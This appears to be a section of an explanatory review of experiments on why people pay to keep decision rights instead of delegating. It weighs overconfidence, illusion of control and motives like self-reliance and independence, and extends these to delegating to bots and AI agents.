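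They also tested for an illusion of control, the feeling that chance events turn out better when one is involved in them. A principal with this illusion might think that a project with a 50 percent chance of success would be more likely to succeed if she ran it. She would then keep the decision because she expected more money, and the researchers would mistake her belief for an intrinsic value. This illusion was also uncorrelated with the premium. Buffat and colleagues collected the same two measures in Cologne and again found no correlation.

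These checks make it less likely that loss aversion or an illusion of control produced the premium, but they don't rule it out. If a short task measures loss aversion imprecisely, it may show no correlation even though loss aversion contributes to the premium. Something that affects everyone about equally would also raise the average premium without creating much difference between people's premiums.

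Bartling and colleagues also found that principals with high premiums in one game tended to have high premiums in others, and they interpret this as a sign of a fairly stable personal preference. The correlation was only moderate, however, so a principal's premium in one game is a poor guide to her premium in another. Some of the correlation could also come from stable habits in how principals price lotteries.

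### Asking for a price directly

Later researchers have reversed the procedure. They first look for two options that a person likes equally and then ask what she would pay to choose between them herself. Since she doesn't mind which option she gets, the right to choose has no instrumental value, and whatever she pays must be for something else.

In Meemann's experiment, participants used a slider to adjust the odds in one of two lotteries until they liked both equally. They could then offer up to 20 points for the right to choose between them. Otherwise, chance or another participant would choose for them, depending on the treatment. On average, participants offered a positive number of points, and they offered more when the stakes were higher. This supports Bartling and colleagues' finding on stakes, using a very different measure of the value of control.

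Meemann's measure is also biased. A participant who preferred to leave the choice to chance or to someone else could only decline to buy the right, which Meemann counted as a value of zero. The average therefore reflects how much some participants liked choosing but not how much others disliked it.

Meemann's procedure and that of Bartling and colleagues both rely on the random draw to elicit honest answers. Meemann notes that economists often criticize this mechanism for failing to reveal what people really want, although she cites a recent experiment in which people understood it well and answered close to optimally.

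Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used simple choices instead. Herz had also helped design the original experiment. Their 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery always paid 600 points with a probability of 25 percent and 1,600 with a probability of 75 percent. An algorithm adjusted the higher prize of the other lottery until the participant seemed indifferent between the two, and checked her answers for contradictions. In ten further choices, she could pay to pick one of the two equally attractive lotteries herself, or let an anonymous participant pick for her. Sometimes the price was negative, so she would receive a bonus for choosing.

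Participants paid 67 points on average to choose for themselves, or 5 percent of the first lottery's expected value. Among the 49 percent whose earlier choices were highly consistent, the figure was 5.6 percent. If confusion explained why participants paid to choose, this group should have paid less. Participants who kept the right to choose and then had to use it also split almost evenly between the two lotteries, as indifferent people should.

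This is much stronger evidence that some people pay for the right to choose than it is of how much they pay. The average was less than a third of the 16.7 percent in the original experiment, but the two percentages measure different things. Bartling and colleagues' principals decided how a project would be run, set its chance of success and affected another person's earnings, whereas Freundt and colleagues' participants only picked one of two lotteries for themselves. People may care more about the larger decision right, or part of the difference may come from errors in the more complicated experiment.

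Freundt and colleagues' method also measures dislike of choosing. In their experiment, 53.8 percent of participants were willing to pay to keep the choice, and they paid an average of 14 percent of the lottery's expected value. Another 27.1 percent were willing to pay to have somebody else choose, and they paid an average of 9 percent. The overall average premium of 5 percent therefore describes few of the participants.

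## Telling a taste for control from overconfidence

Overconfidence is the main rival to a taste for control as an explanation of under-delegation, since both would lead people to keep decisions that an agent would handle better. The woman selling her bike may do the haggling because she enjoys it, or because she overestimates her skill. Freundt and colleagues' participants chose between lotteries with known odds, so it made no difference how highly they rated their own judgement, but most decisions that people could delegate require judgement.

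To tell a taste for control from overconfidence, researchers need to know what the principal believes. Suppose a good decision earns her $20 and a bad one earns nothing. She thinks she would succeed with probability s and the agent with probability m. If she cares only about money, she keeps the decision when s is greater than m. If she values control as much as an increase of k in the probability of success, she keeps it when s + k is greater than m. Overconfidence raises s above her true chance of success, while a taste for control makes k positive. If she states s and m in advance and then keeps a decision even though s is less than m, her stated beliefs can't explain that choice.

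### Betting on one's own answers

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014; details in the 2012 working paper) had people bet either on themselves or on a partner. Each participant saw ten logic puzzles from a quiz she would take later and ten from a different quiz her partner would take. She looked at each puzzle for 15 seconds, then estimated the chance that whoever was taking that quiz would solve it given a full minute.

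She learned only then that she would also make ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she solved a particular puzzle from her quiz, and the other paid $20 if her partner solved a particular puzzle from his. The screen showed the two probabilities she had stated but didn't show the puzzles again, so she had little opportunity to revise her beliefs. Her attitude to risk couldn't affect the choice, because both bets paid $20 or nothing. She chooses whose performance her money will depend on, but this isn't quite delegation, because her partner decides nothing on her behalf.

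Each puzzle was equally likely to come up in a bet, so people with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. Given their stated beliefs, participants should have done so in 56.4 percent of cases. They actually did so in 64.9 percent, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets. By these figures, overconfidence accounts for 6.4 of the 14.9 percentage points above one half, or 43 percent.

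The working paper supports a larger role for overconfidence. There, the 64.9 percent rate comes from 22 participants who saw the puzzles when they chose and never stated probabilities. Participants who had stated their beliefs bet on themselves 59.9 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 56.3 percent. By these figures, overconfidence explains about two-thirds of the excess, and a taste for control the remaining third.

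Owens and colleagues suspect that people were less willing to choose control when the screen made it obvious that it was the worse bet. If so, the group of 22 better shows how much people want control. But these participants had the puzzles in front of them and may have felt surer of solving them than people who saw only a number. If they did, overconfidence explains some of the difference. The estimate of one-third is safer because the beliefs and the choices come from the same people.

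Participants gave up a better chance of winning to keep control mainly when the difference was small. When the two stated probabilities were within ten percentage points of each other, people bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8 percent. When the probabilities were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. Careless mistakes would also be most common when the bets were similar, but they should favour the partner about as often as the participant.

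The range of 8 to 15 percent comes from two ways of reading the same choices. Suppose a participant bets on herself when she and her partner are equally likely to succeed, but on her partner when his chance is 20 percentage points higher. She would switch at a gap somewhere between 0 and 20 points. If the researchers assume she switches at the midpoint, her control premium is 10 points, or $2 of expected winnings. On a stricter reading she has no premium, because she never turned down the better bet. The average premium was $1.19 with midpoints and $0.62 on the stricter reading, compared with average earnings of about $8 from the bets.

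On the stricter reading, 18 of the 69 participants who followed a consistent rule had a positive premium, 45 had none, and six preferred to bet on their partner. Most of the evidence for a taste for control therefore comes from about a quarter of these participants.

### When a taste for control looks like overconfidence

Owens and colleagues rewarded accurate beliefs with a method much like the one Bartling and colleagues used for certainty equivalents. A participant states her chance of solving a puzzle, and the computer draws a random probability. If the draw is lower than her stated chance, she wins $20 for solving the puzzle. If it is higher, she plays a lottery that pays $20 with the probability drawn. A participant who wants only money should state her true belief, but one who likes to win by her own efforts should overstate it, because that makes the lottery less likely.

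Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured this effect in an experiment with 610 students. Each student estimated her chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. For one group, the alternative to a bet on the quiz was an ordinary lottery. For the other, the alternative also depended on the student's own performance, on an earlier memory task, so she had no reason to exaggerate in order to bet on herself.

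The average estimate was 64.2 percent in the group with the ordinary lottery and 54.5 percent in the other group. If everyone had accurate beliefs, the average would be about 50 percent, so more than two-thirds of what looked like overconfidence was deliberate exaggeration. The second procedure was more complicated, which might have affected the answers, although everyone had to pass a comprehension test first.

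In Benoît and colleagues' model, a person who believes she will succeed with probability π reports π(1 + C), where C is the extra value of winning by her own performance, as a fraction of the prize's value. They estimate C at about 0.18. Suppose a participant in the quiz experiment thinks she has a 50 percent chance of solving her puzzle and her partner has a 55 percent chance of solving his. She would report 59 percent for herself and 55 percent for him, and then bet on herself. She would knowingly give up five percentage points, or $1 in expected winnings, for the sake of control, but judging by her reports, we would conclude that she was merely overconfident and had chosen the bet she thought more likely to win.

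Owens and colleagues had anticipated this problem and described their estimate as a lower bound. When Benoît and colleagues repeated the Owens method of eliciting beliefs, it raised people's estimates of their own success by only three percentage points, although the participants may have been tired by then. A distortion of that size would change only the closer bets, but it still means the two-thirds estimate for overconfidence is probably too high.

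### Choosing between shapes

Overconfidence should matter less in a task that nobody can be good at. In an experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants first chose between two shapes 120 times and saw the result each time. Half of the choices were for gains, where the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one nothing, and half were for losses, where the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one £10. The researchers asked participants to discover the rules, if any, that made some shapes better. There were no rules, and every participant was right half the time.

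Participants then faced 120 new pairs. For each pair, they saw an algorithm's success rate and fee before deciding whether to let it pick. Suppose the algorithm is right 90 percent of the time and charges £2. A participant who delegates then earns 0.9 × £10 − £2 = £7 on average, compared with £5 if she picks for herself. If she believes she is right 57 percent of the time, the average self-rating, she expects £5.70 from her own pick and should still delegate. If the fee were £3.50, delegating would earn £5.50 on average, so overconfidence alone could make her refuse.

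Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state that participants paid the fee only when the algorithm was right, but in their worked example they subtract it every time, as in the calculation here. Charging only for correct picks would make delegation slightly more attractive, raising the value of the £2 offer to £7.20.

Delegating was the better choice half the time, but the 50 participants delegated only about 29 percent of the time. They kept about 47 percent of the picks they should have delegated and delegated about 5 percent of those they should have kept, a lopsided pattern that random mistakes would not produce. The rates were almost the same for gains and losses.

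The researchers then judged each participant by her own estimate of her accuracy instead of the true 50 percent. When playing for gains, participants still kept 44 percent of the picks they should have delegated by this standard, and wrongly delegated about 9 percent of the rest. The researchers also estimated that, on average, delegating had to earn a participant £8.15 before she was as likely to delegate as not, £3.15 more than she could expect on her own. Correcting for overconfidence reduces this premium to £2.50 for gains, and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses. Overconfidence therefore explains only about a fifth of the premium for gains and a sixth for losses.

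The correction depends on a self-rating that participants gave at the end of the study. They saw no results during the second half, so they may have been more confident while deciding than afterwards. They also saw each pair before deciding whether to delegate. Participants who thought they had spotted a rule might have felt sure about some pairs and had no idea about others, and kept the ones they felt sure about. An overall self-rating of 57 percent wouldn't show this. Owens and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about each puzzle separately.

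Participants also saw no results in the second half, so they never learned what their refusals cost them, and the experiment can't show whether they would have kept refusing with experience. Fifty people are too few to estimate the premium precisely, especially for losses, where it varied greatly from person to person. Some participants may also have refused because the advisors were algorithms, a possibility that later experiments with machine agents address.

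Another finding gives reason to doubt Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' conclusion that people knowingly paid for control. Participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average, but they correlated more strongly with how good participants thought they were at picking shapes (0.49) than with how well they had actually delegated. Since nobody was good at picking shapes, some of participants' apparent insight into their delegation may be general self-confidence.

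### Illusion of control and hindsight bias

Bartling and colleagues found no link between the control premium and the illusion of control, but they measured the illusion with a separate task. In *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, Sloof and von Siemens (2014) asked people about the same decision they were paying to make.

Their 138 participants spent five minutes adding numbers and five minutes counting letters, for 10 cents per correct answer. Adding was easier and paid better, and 95 percent preferred it. They then had to do one of the two again, and a choice between "Task A" and "Task B" determined which. Nobody knew which label stood for which activity. Each participant could offer up to 50 cents to have her own choice count instead of another participant's. She also stated how likely she was to get her preferred activity if her own choice counted and if the other participant's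 did.

The 26 percent of participants who thought they were more likely to get the prize if they chose for themselves offered an average of 26 cents for the right to choose, compared with 16 cents among the others. But the 53 percent who correctly believed that their chance was one half either way still offered 15 cents on average, so they must have had some reason to pay other than improving their chances.

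To estimate how much the illusion might explain, Sloof and von Siemens calculated how much the right should have seemed worth to each participant, given her beliefs. If she earns €1.80 more by adding numbers and believes that choosing for herself makes this activity 10 percentage points more likely, the right should seem worth 18 cents. This value averaged 8.3 cents across all participants, or 44 percent of the average offer of 18.8 cents. The researchers describe this as the least that the illusion might explain, because some people also enjoyed adding more than the alternative.

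The 44 percent figure may be too high. Nobody could offer more than 50 cents, but someone with a strong enough illusion would count as valuing the right at much more. If the people with an illusion had offered the same 15 cents as those with correct beliefs, the average offer would have fallen by only about 16 percent. A taste for control may also have inflated the stated beliefs, because the researchers rewarded accuracy in the way that Benoît and colleagues criticize. Since that taste would have raised offers too, beliefs and offers could be correlated without any illusion.

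Earlier sessions with 114 other people, who earned nothing for accurate beliefs, provide a partial check. On average, these participants thought they were slightly less likely to get their preferred activity if they chose for themselves. The illusion therefore can't explain why their average offer was positive, although those with stronger illusions offered more. These sessions differed in other ways, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

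Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, can distort a principal's view of what an agent knows. Suppose the bike seller expects $1,400, and her agent sells the bike for $1,700. If she later remembers expecting about $1,600, she will think the agent's information was worth little.

Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015), in *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, tested for such an effect during the 2010 football World Cup. Participants predicted results and later recalled their predictions, which showed how far each person's memory had shifted toward the actual results. In a delegation game, those with hindsight bias failed to delegate optimally more often than the others. The researchers measured the bias rather than causing it, so people prone to it may also have differed in other ways that affect delegation.

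### What accurate feedback should change

The split between preference and misjudgement varies from one decision to another. Beliefs explain about two-thirds of the excess self-reliance in the puzzle experiment but only about a fifth of the control premium for gains in the shape experiment. People can misjudge their ability at puzzles much more easily than their luck with shapes, particularly after seeing 120 results from the shapes. Haggling over a bike is more like solving a puzzle, so misjudgement probably matters more for the seller than it did for people picking shapes.

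Even for one person, the split between overconfidence and a taste for control may not be well defined, because a refusal to delegate can depend on both. In the earlier example, the seller loses $100 on average by pricing the bike herself and $48 by delegating. Suppose she wrongly believes that her own pricing would cost her only $70, and that control is worth $30 to her. She refuses to delegate because doing so seems to cost her $78, the $48 loss plus the $30 value of control. She would delegate if she knew the true figure of $100, or if she kept her false belief but had no taste for control, since $48 is less than $70.

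Accurate feedback would correct her belief about her own pricing, and here that is enough to make her delegate, even though she still values control at $30. If she valued it at $60, she would refuse to delegate even after seeing the true figures, because her wish to decide for herself doesn't rest on a mistake about earnings.

Owens and colleagues' experiment offers a limited test, because they gave some groups more information before asking for their beliefs.

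| Information about the partner | Bets on self predicted from beliefs | Actual bets on self | Average individual premium, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle only | 56.2% | 60.6% | 4.1 points |
| Also his own estimate of his chances | 53.3% | 59.1% | 6.9 points |
| Also his score on a practice quiz and the puzzle's past success rate | 59.3% | 59.7% | 7.7 points |

The average individual premium didn't fall with better information, as we should expect if it reflects a preference for control. But participants in the best-informed group bet on themselves almost exactly as often as their beliefs predicted. Owens and colleagues attribute this to a few participants who repeatedly took worse bets on their partners, offsetting the others' taste for control. Each average premium is based on only 20 to 28 people, so it's hard to be sure of these results.

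The best-informed participants also became more realistic about themselves. On puzzles they went on to get wrong, they put their own chances at 47 percent on average, compared with 62 percent in the least-informed group. But they became more pessimistic about their partners too, so their beliefs still favoured themselves in most bets. Feedback that makes a principal humbler won't lead her to delegate more if it lowers her opinion of the agent just as much. The bike seller needs to compare how her prices and the agent's would have done on the same bikes. She should also write down her price before she sees the result, or hindsight bias may persuade her that she knew it all along.

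Delegation rose early in the 50-round version of Fehr and colleagues' card game, which suggests that some principals were correcting mistakes. Those who still kept nearly every decision may have valued control, or they may have learned little about delegating because they rarely tried it.

Feedback could also reduce the control premium itself. In Benoît and colleagues' model, people enjoy winning by their own performance, so control is worth less to someone who expects to win less often. With C at 0.18 and a prize of $20, winning by her own performance is worth an extra $3.60 to her. If feedback lowers her estimate of her chances from 60 to 40 percent, the expected value of that extra falls from $2.16 to $1.44. Benoît and colleagues found only mixed evidence that the taste for control depends on confidence in this way. If it does, a seller who learns that she haggles badly will expect to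 gain less money by haggling and will also enjoy the prospect less.

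## Why people value control and who does not

Accurate feedback would correct the seller's mistakes about her own skill, but she might still want to haggle herself. She may enjoy striking the deal, or she may dislike letting another person decide what her bike sells for. Her reason matters when the agent is an AI, because an AI would also haggle for her but wouldn't put another person in charge of the sale.

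### Four motives

Researchers have proposed four motives for valuing a decision right in itself. Self-reliance is the wish to carry out one's own decision. Independence, also called non-interference, is the wish not to be subject to another person's choice. Power is the wish to decide for other people or to affect what they get. Freedom of choice is the wish for one's own preferences to determine what one gets.

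In *Freedom, Power and Interference*, Neri and Rommeswinkel illustrate three of these with a trip to the cinema. John and his siblings agree in advance that he will pick the film they all watch. If the cinema is showing a drama and a comedy, the agreement gives him freedom, power over his siblings and non-interference, meaning protection from their choices. If it is showing only the comedy, he has no freedom and no power, because everyone will watch the comedy whatever he prefers. He still has non-interference, because his siblings can't impose a film on him.

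They also define a precise measure of freedom. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer option A or option B. If she decides, her chance of getting A is 1 when she prefers A, compared with ½ before anyone knows her preference. In its simplest form, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these chances, averaged over the possible cases. Here both cases give log₂(1/½) = 1, so her freedom is 1. If she gets A half the time whatever she prefers, the ratio is 1 and her freedom is 0. The same calculation measures interference when it uses another person's preferences instead of hers, and power when it uses her preferences and another person's outcome.

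Self-reliance differs from freedom because it depends on who makes the decision as well as whose preferences prevail. An assistant who always guessed a person's wishes correctly would leave her freedom at 1, but she would no longer make the decision herself.

### Replacing the agent with a bot

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment of Bartling and colleagues with students in France and Japan. They kept its two steps, the effort requirement and the pricing of lotteries, but varied who would take over if the principal delegated. Their analysis covers 274 principals, each of whom faced only one kind of agent.

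For some principals, the agent was another student, as in the original. For others, it was a computer program, or bot, and the principal's decision affected only herself. A third group also faced a bot, but it decided on behalf of a passive student, who received the agent's payoffs. The bot always picked the version of the project that paid the agent's side more. It chose its effort at random, with every level from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the principals knew this.

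With a human agent, a principal might want to keep control out of self-reliance, independence or power. With only a bot, no other person can interfere with her or be in her power, so self-reliance is the only one of these motives left. If the bot decides for a passive student, the principal's choices affect the student's earnings but no other person's choices affect hers, so both self-reliance and power could motivate her. The researchers could therefore measure the value of independence by subtracting the premium with a bot and a passive student from the premium with a human agent. They measured the value of power by subtracting the premium with only a bot from the premium with a bot and a passive student.

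| Who takes over if the principal delegates | Possible motives for keeping control | Average premium in France (points) | Average premium in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human agent | Self-reliance, independence, power | 42.3 | 18.9 |
| A bot | Self-reliance | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| A bot deciding for a passive human | Self-reliance, power | 42.7 | 31.3 |

All six premiums are clearly above zero and amount to between 10 and 23 percent of what the lotteries were worth to the principals. Self-reliance is the only motive with a significant positive value, at 36.7 points in France and 40.0 in Japan. In France, the values of independence (−0.4 points) and power (6.0 points) do not differ significantly from zero. In Japan, both are negative, at −12.4 and −8.6 points, but the evidence that they differ from zero is weak. The researchers were surprised, because they had expected all three motives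 to matter.

The Japanese results are also odd because replacing a human agent with a bot more than doubled the premium, even though it removed two possible reasons to keep control. The difference is statistically significant. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have disliked having independence and power. Trust in the human agent could also explain the result. Of the Japanese principals with a human agent, 51 percent said they thought the other player cared about their outcomes, and those principals demanded less effort. On average, Japanese principals demanded an effort of 52 from a human and 61 from a bot. But trust can't be the full explanation, because they demanded only 55 from a bot that decided for a passive student.

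The bot chose its effort at random, so principals might have been paying to avoid randomness. The researchers checked this with 172 more principals in Rennes and Osaka. In two of the new treatments, the bot chose one effort, either 50 or 60, with 95 percent probability. If people had been paying to avoid randomness, a predictable bot should have lowered the premium. In Rennes, the premium rose from 32 points with the random bot to 47 and 38 with the predictable ones. In Osaka, it fell from 39 to about 33 with both, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A dislike of randomness is therefore an unlikely explanation. But even the predictable bots had no skill or knowledge that the principals lacked, so the experiment did not test how people feel about a machine that knows more than they do.

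Ferreira and colleagues' results don't rule out a modest role for independence. In France, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so independence could be worth as much as 12 points, more than a quarter of the premium with a human agent. French agents also picked the principal's favourite version in 32 percent of games, which the bot never did. If principals expected this generosity, they would have asked human agents for less effort, and the estimated value of independence would be too low. However, French principals asked for about the same effort from humans as from bots.

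The estimate for self-reliance has a different weakness. The researchers counted the whole premium with the bot as self-reliance, including anything that inflates the premium in every treatment. The estimates for independence and power are differences between treatments, so errors that affect both treatments equally cancel out. The researchers calculate that common distortions in how people weigh probabilities could account for 9.5 points in France and 6 in Japan. Careless pricing could account for more. Even with the bot, the premium rose with the stakes and with the alignment of interests, as it would if principals had named the midpoint of each lottery.

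The experiment's evidence that most of the premium doesn't depend on a human agent is therefore stronger than its evidence that people enjoy carrying out their own decisions.

### Paying to keep a partner from choosing

Neri and Rommeswinkel reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an experiment with 244 participants in Cologne. One member of each pair could bid up to 100 points for the right to pick a card. The computer then drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the bidder paid the price and picked a card from one box. Otherwise she paid nothing, and her partner picked a card from another box.

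In most treatments, each box held two cards, one good and one bad for the bidder. One card was also better for the partner, but which one was independent of which was good for the bidder. Whoever picked could see only which card was better for themselves. If the partner picked, the bidder therefore had an even chance of getting her good card, and he could not help or harm her on purpose.

Suppose the good card pays her 100 points and the bad one nothing. She gets 100 if she picks and 50 on average if her partner does, so a bidder who cares only about her average earnings should bid 50. The median bid in this round was between 66 and 80, depending on the treatment. People who dislike risk should bid more than 50, so the researchers measured each person's attitude to risk with separate choices between lotteries and sure payments. In the rounds they could compare, bids were about 14 points higher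 than those choices implied.

To test whether people value the decision right because it gives them power over their partner, the researchers included ten rounds in which the partner earned 70 points whichever card the bidder picked. Bidders had no power over their partner's earnings in these rounds, but they bid about as much as in comparable rounds where they did.

Neri and Rommeswinkel tested for a taste for freedom with a treatment in which the bidder's box held only one card, which was good for her. The decision right then gave her no choice to make and only kept her partner from choosing for her. The median bid across all rounds was 50 points in this treatment, compared with 40 in the treatments where she could choose. They conclude that people value decision rights mainly because they dislike others interfering in their outcomes. They found no conclusive evidence of a taste for freedom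 and none of a taste for power.

How much people would pay to avoid interference is less certain. By one estimate, in the round with payoffs of 100 and 0, losing the decision right was as bad for a typical bidder as losing 35 points. When the estimation allowed for differences between people, the figure fell to between 10 and 12 points.

### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that the card game leaves little room for self-reliance. Principals in France and Japan had already decided how they would run the project, so delegating meant giving up their own plan. The bidders in Cologne bid before they saw the cards, and a winner only had to take the card that was obviously better for her. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that wanting to carry out a decision already made, unlike simply being able to choose, may crowd out the desire for independence.

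The principals could also demand a minimum effort, and an agent took over only if he chose at least that much. A bidder who lost the right had no say in what her partner did, which may have made his choice feel more like interference.

How the motives are measured may matter just as much. In each experiment, whatever the comparisons between treatments can't explain is attributed to one motive. Ferreira and colleagues count any premium that remains with a bot as self-reliance. Neri and Rommeswinkel count any unexplained bidding that remains with a single card as a dislike of interference. Some people may have bid too much by mistake, since 42 percent initially gave a wrong answer when asked what a successful bidder would pay, although the researchers then corrected them. Neither experiment includes a treatment that removes every motive for control, which would show how large a premium arises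 from error alone.

Neri and Rommeswinkel also didn't test directly whether it matters that a person chooses, which they could have done by having a computer pick at random in place of the partner in the card game. Freundt and colleagues made a similar comparison after their main experiment, running a version with 195 other people in which a coin toss, rather than another participant, would pick the lottery for anyone who gave up the choice. The average payment fell from 67 points to 33. Among the 97 people whose earlier choices had been most consistent, it was only 15, too little to distinguish from zero.

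This suggests that about half of what people paid in the main experiment was to avoid having another person choose for them. The two versions ran more than a year apart with different participants, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Delegating to a coin may also not feel like giving up control, because it amounts to choosing a gamble.

Meemann also compared chance with a human decision-maker, and her findings lie between those of the other studies. The main motive in her experiment was self-determination, the wish to cause and control one's own outcomes, which is close to self-reliance. A dislike of interference mattered only when people stood to lose money. She found no significant effect of aversion to paternalism, a stronger objection to others deciding on one's behalf.

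These results are compatible if the mix of motives depends on the decision. People who only pick a card or a lottery have little to carry out, so more of the premium can come from disliking another person's choice. Self-reliance may matter more when they run a project. Haggling over a bike is more like running a project, because the seller has to plan an asking price, respond to offers and decide when to stop. But no experiment has varied how much people have to carry out while holding all else constant, so this explanation is a guess.

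Power did not significantly raise the premium in either Ferreira and colleagues' experiment or Neri and Rommeswinkel's, but some people might still pay for power over others, even if it adds little to the value of deciding their own affairs. The bidders in Cologne never learned which card their partners preferred, so they couldn't tell how their power affected their partners. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge that this may have made it less satisfying. Freundt and colleagues distinguish the desire to influence others from the desire to choose for oneself, and cite *Preferences for Power* (2020) by Pikulina and Tergiman as a study of the former.

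### People who would rather not decide

Estimates of how many people value control for its own sake vary widely with the method. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, 89 percent of principals had a positive average premium. In Freundt and colleagues' main experiment, just over half paid to choose, while about a quarter paid to have someone else choose. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Fribourg laboratory with higher stakes, 46 percent of the 123 students analyzed paid to choose, 32 percent would pay nothing either way, and 23 percent paid to avoid choosing.

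The lower figures are probably closer to the truth for simple choices, because they come from the simpler method. With the more complicated method, an error that slightly raised everyone's measured premium could make people who don't care about control appear to value it.

Some people who pay to avoid choosing may like leaving a close decision to chance. Freundt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 29 percent of participants paid to have a random device choose between lotteries for them. In their own data, 34 percent of people who wavered somewhat when comparing the lotteries paid to delegate, compared with 22 percent of people whose choices were highly consistent. Others may want to avoid blame for a bad result.

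It is hard to predict who will pay for control. On average, men paid more to choose, as did people who described themselves as willing to take risks. Trust in others made no difference. What people paid was also essentially unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about how much control they feel they have, how capable they feel and how much they want to be in control. So asking the seller whether she likes being in charge would reveal little about how much she would pay for it.

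How much a person values control may also depend on whom she decides with. Buffat and colleagues expected pairs to care less about control than individuals, because earlier research suggested that groups focus more on outcomes, but only the pairs who worked together smoothly did. These pairs' premium was not significantly different from zero in four of the ten games, whereas individuals had a significant premium in every game.

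Pairs who worked together badly had a premium more than twice that of individuals, which counts against self-reliance as the explanation for the smooth pairs' low premium. A joint decision is only partly one's own in either kind of pair, so self-reliance should lower the premium in both. Members of the pairs who worked badly first proposed the same minimum effort for the agent only 72 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the smooth pairs. Arguments over the answers, or mistakes in them, may explain their high premium better than any of the four motives.

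Meemann found that people also valued the right to decide more when the decision was riskier and when the stakes were higher. They valued it more when they stood to gain money than when they stood to lose it, but only if the alternative was leaving the decision to chance. When another person would decide instead, they valued it about as much for losses as for gains. This fits her finding that people mind interference mainly when they have something to lose.

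### What the motives imply for a machine agent

If the seller values control out of self-reliance, her premium should persist when the agent is a machine, because a deal struck by an AI agent is no more her own work than one struck by a friend. Ferreira and colleagues' results support this, since using a bot lowered the premium only slightly in France and raised it in Japan.

If a seller dislikes being subject to other people's choices, her premium for control should shrink when she delegates to an AI agent instead of a person, as the premium did when Freundt and colleagues replaced a person with a coin. But an AI agent, unlike a coin, has a vendor. If the vendor's aims affect what the agent accepts, her outcome depends on another person's preferences, which is interference by Neri and Rommeswinkel's definition. A seller who knows this may object to the agent almost as much as to a human.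 This part of the premium should therefore depend on whose interests she thinks the agent serves.

Wanting power over the agent gives her no reason to keep the decision from a machine, though she might still enjoy having power over the buyer. If she values freedom of choice, she could be content with an agent that learned what she wanted and reliably acted on it, because her preferences would still determine the result. Such an agent would not satisfy a desire for self-reliance.

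Suppose the seller values keeping control from a human agent at $60, and delegating would earn her $52 more on average, so she refuses to delegate. Now suppose delegating to an AI agent would earn her the same $52. If half of the $60 came from a dislike of other people deciding for her, and she sees no person behind the AI, control is now worth only $30 to her and she delegates. If all of it came from self-reliance, she still keeps control and forgoes the $52.

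## Whether people also pay to keep control from a machine

A seller who won't let an AI agent haggle for her may want to keep control, or she may doubt that the agent is any good. Researchers don't always separate these two reasons. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on AI help in bargaining, describes people's preference for an AI adviser over an AI delegate both as a control premium and as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they do better than people. In their comments, some participants said they liked having full control, while others said they didn't trust AI bots.

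### Three reasons to refuse

Suppose three sellers each lose $100 on average by pricing their bikes themselves, and all refuse to let an AI agent do it. The first has a control premium. She knows the agent would lose her only $48, but making the decision herself is worth $60 to her. The second distrusts algorithms. She doesn't care who decides, but she expects the agent to lose her $130, when it would lose her $48. The third also expects the agent to lose her $130, and she is right, because her bike has a cracked frame that the agent can't see. Only the first two sellers are under-delegating.

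| Why she refuses | Who would really do better | What she expects of the agent | If she had to choose between a person and a machine with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control premium | The agent | About right | No reason to prefer the person |
| Distrust of algorithms | The agent | Too pessimistic | Prefers the person |
| Correct belief | The seller | About right | No reason to prefer the person |

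The agent's results on similar bikes would show whether a seller's low opinion of it is correct. If the agent does better, it is most useful to see whether she chooses a person or the machine when she can't keep the decision. A control premium gives her no reason to favour the person, because she loses control either way. If she dislikes other people deciding for her, she should favour the machine. Overconfidence can still be mistaken for a control premium in this test, so researchers also need to know how well she thinks she would do herself.

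Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human. This preference can't be a control premium, because neither option left the decision with the respondent. But the survey didn't match the human and the algorithm on performance, so it doesn't show whether respondents were mistaken to prefer the human.

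The experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) used human and algorithmic agents that performed equally well. Participants chose whether their own answers to logic puzzles or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. Some had a human agent and others had an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. Participants saw how well their agent performed before they chose. A difference between the rates of delegation to humans and to algorithms therefore can't come from a real difference in ability, but it could come from a wish to avoid blame, since somebody else's money was at stake.

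### Algorithm aversion and the right to adjust

The term "algorithm aversion" goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. This looks like distrust, because a person who simply likes to decide for herself would mind handing over the decision whether or not she had just seen the algorithm fail.

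In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. People who distrust the algorithm might want to correct its errors. Being able to adjust the output might also make the result feel like their own. The second explanation fits better because a slight adjustment was enough. If the bike seller can change the agent's price by only $10, she can't correct a $300 mistake.

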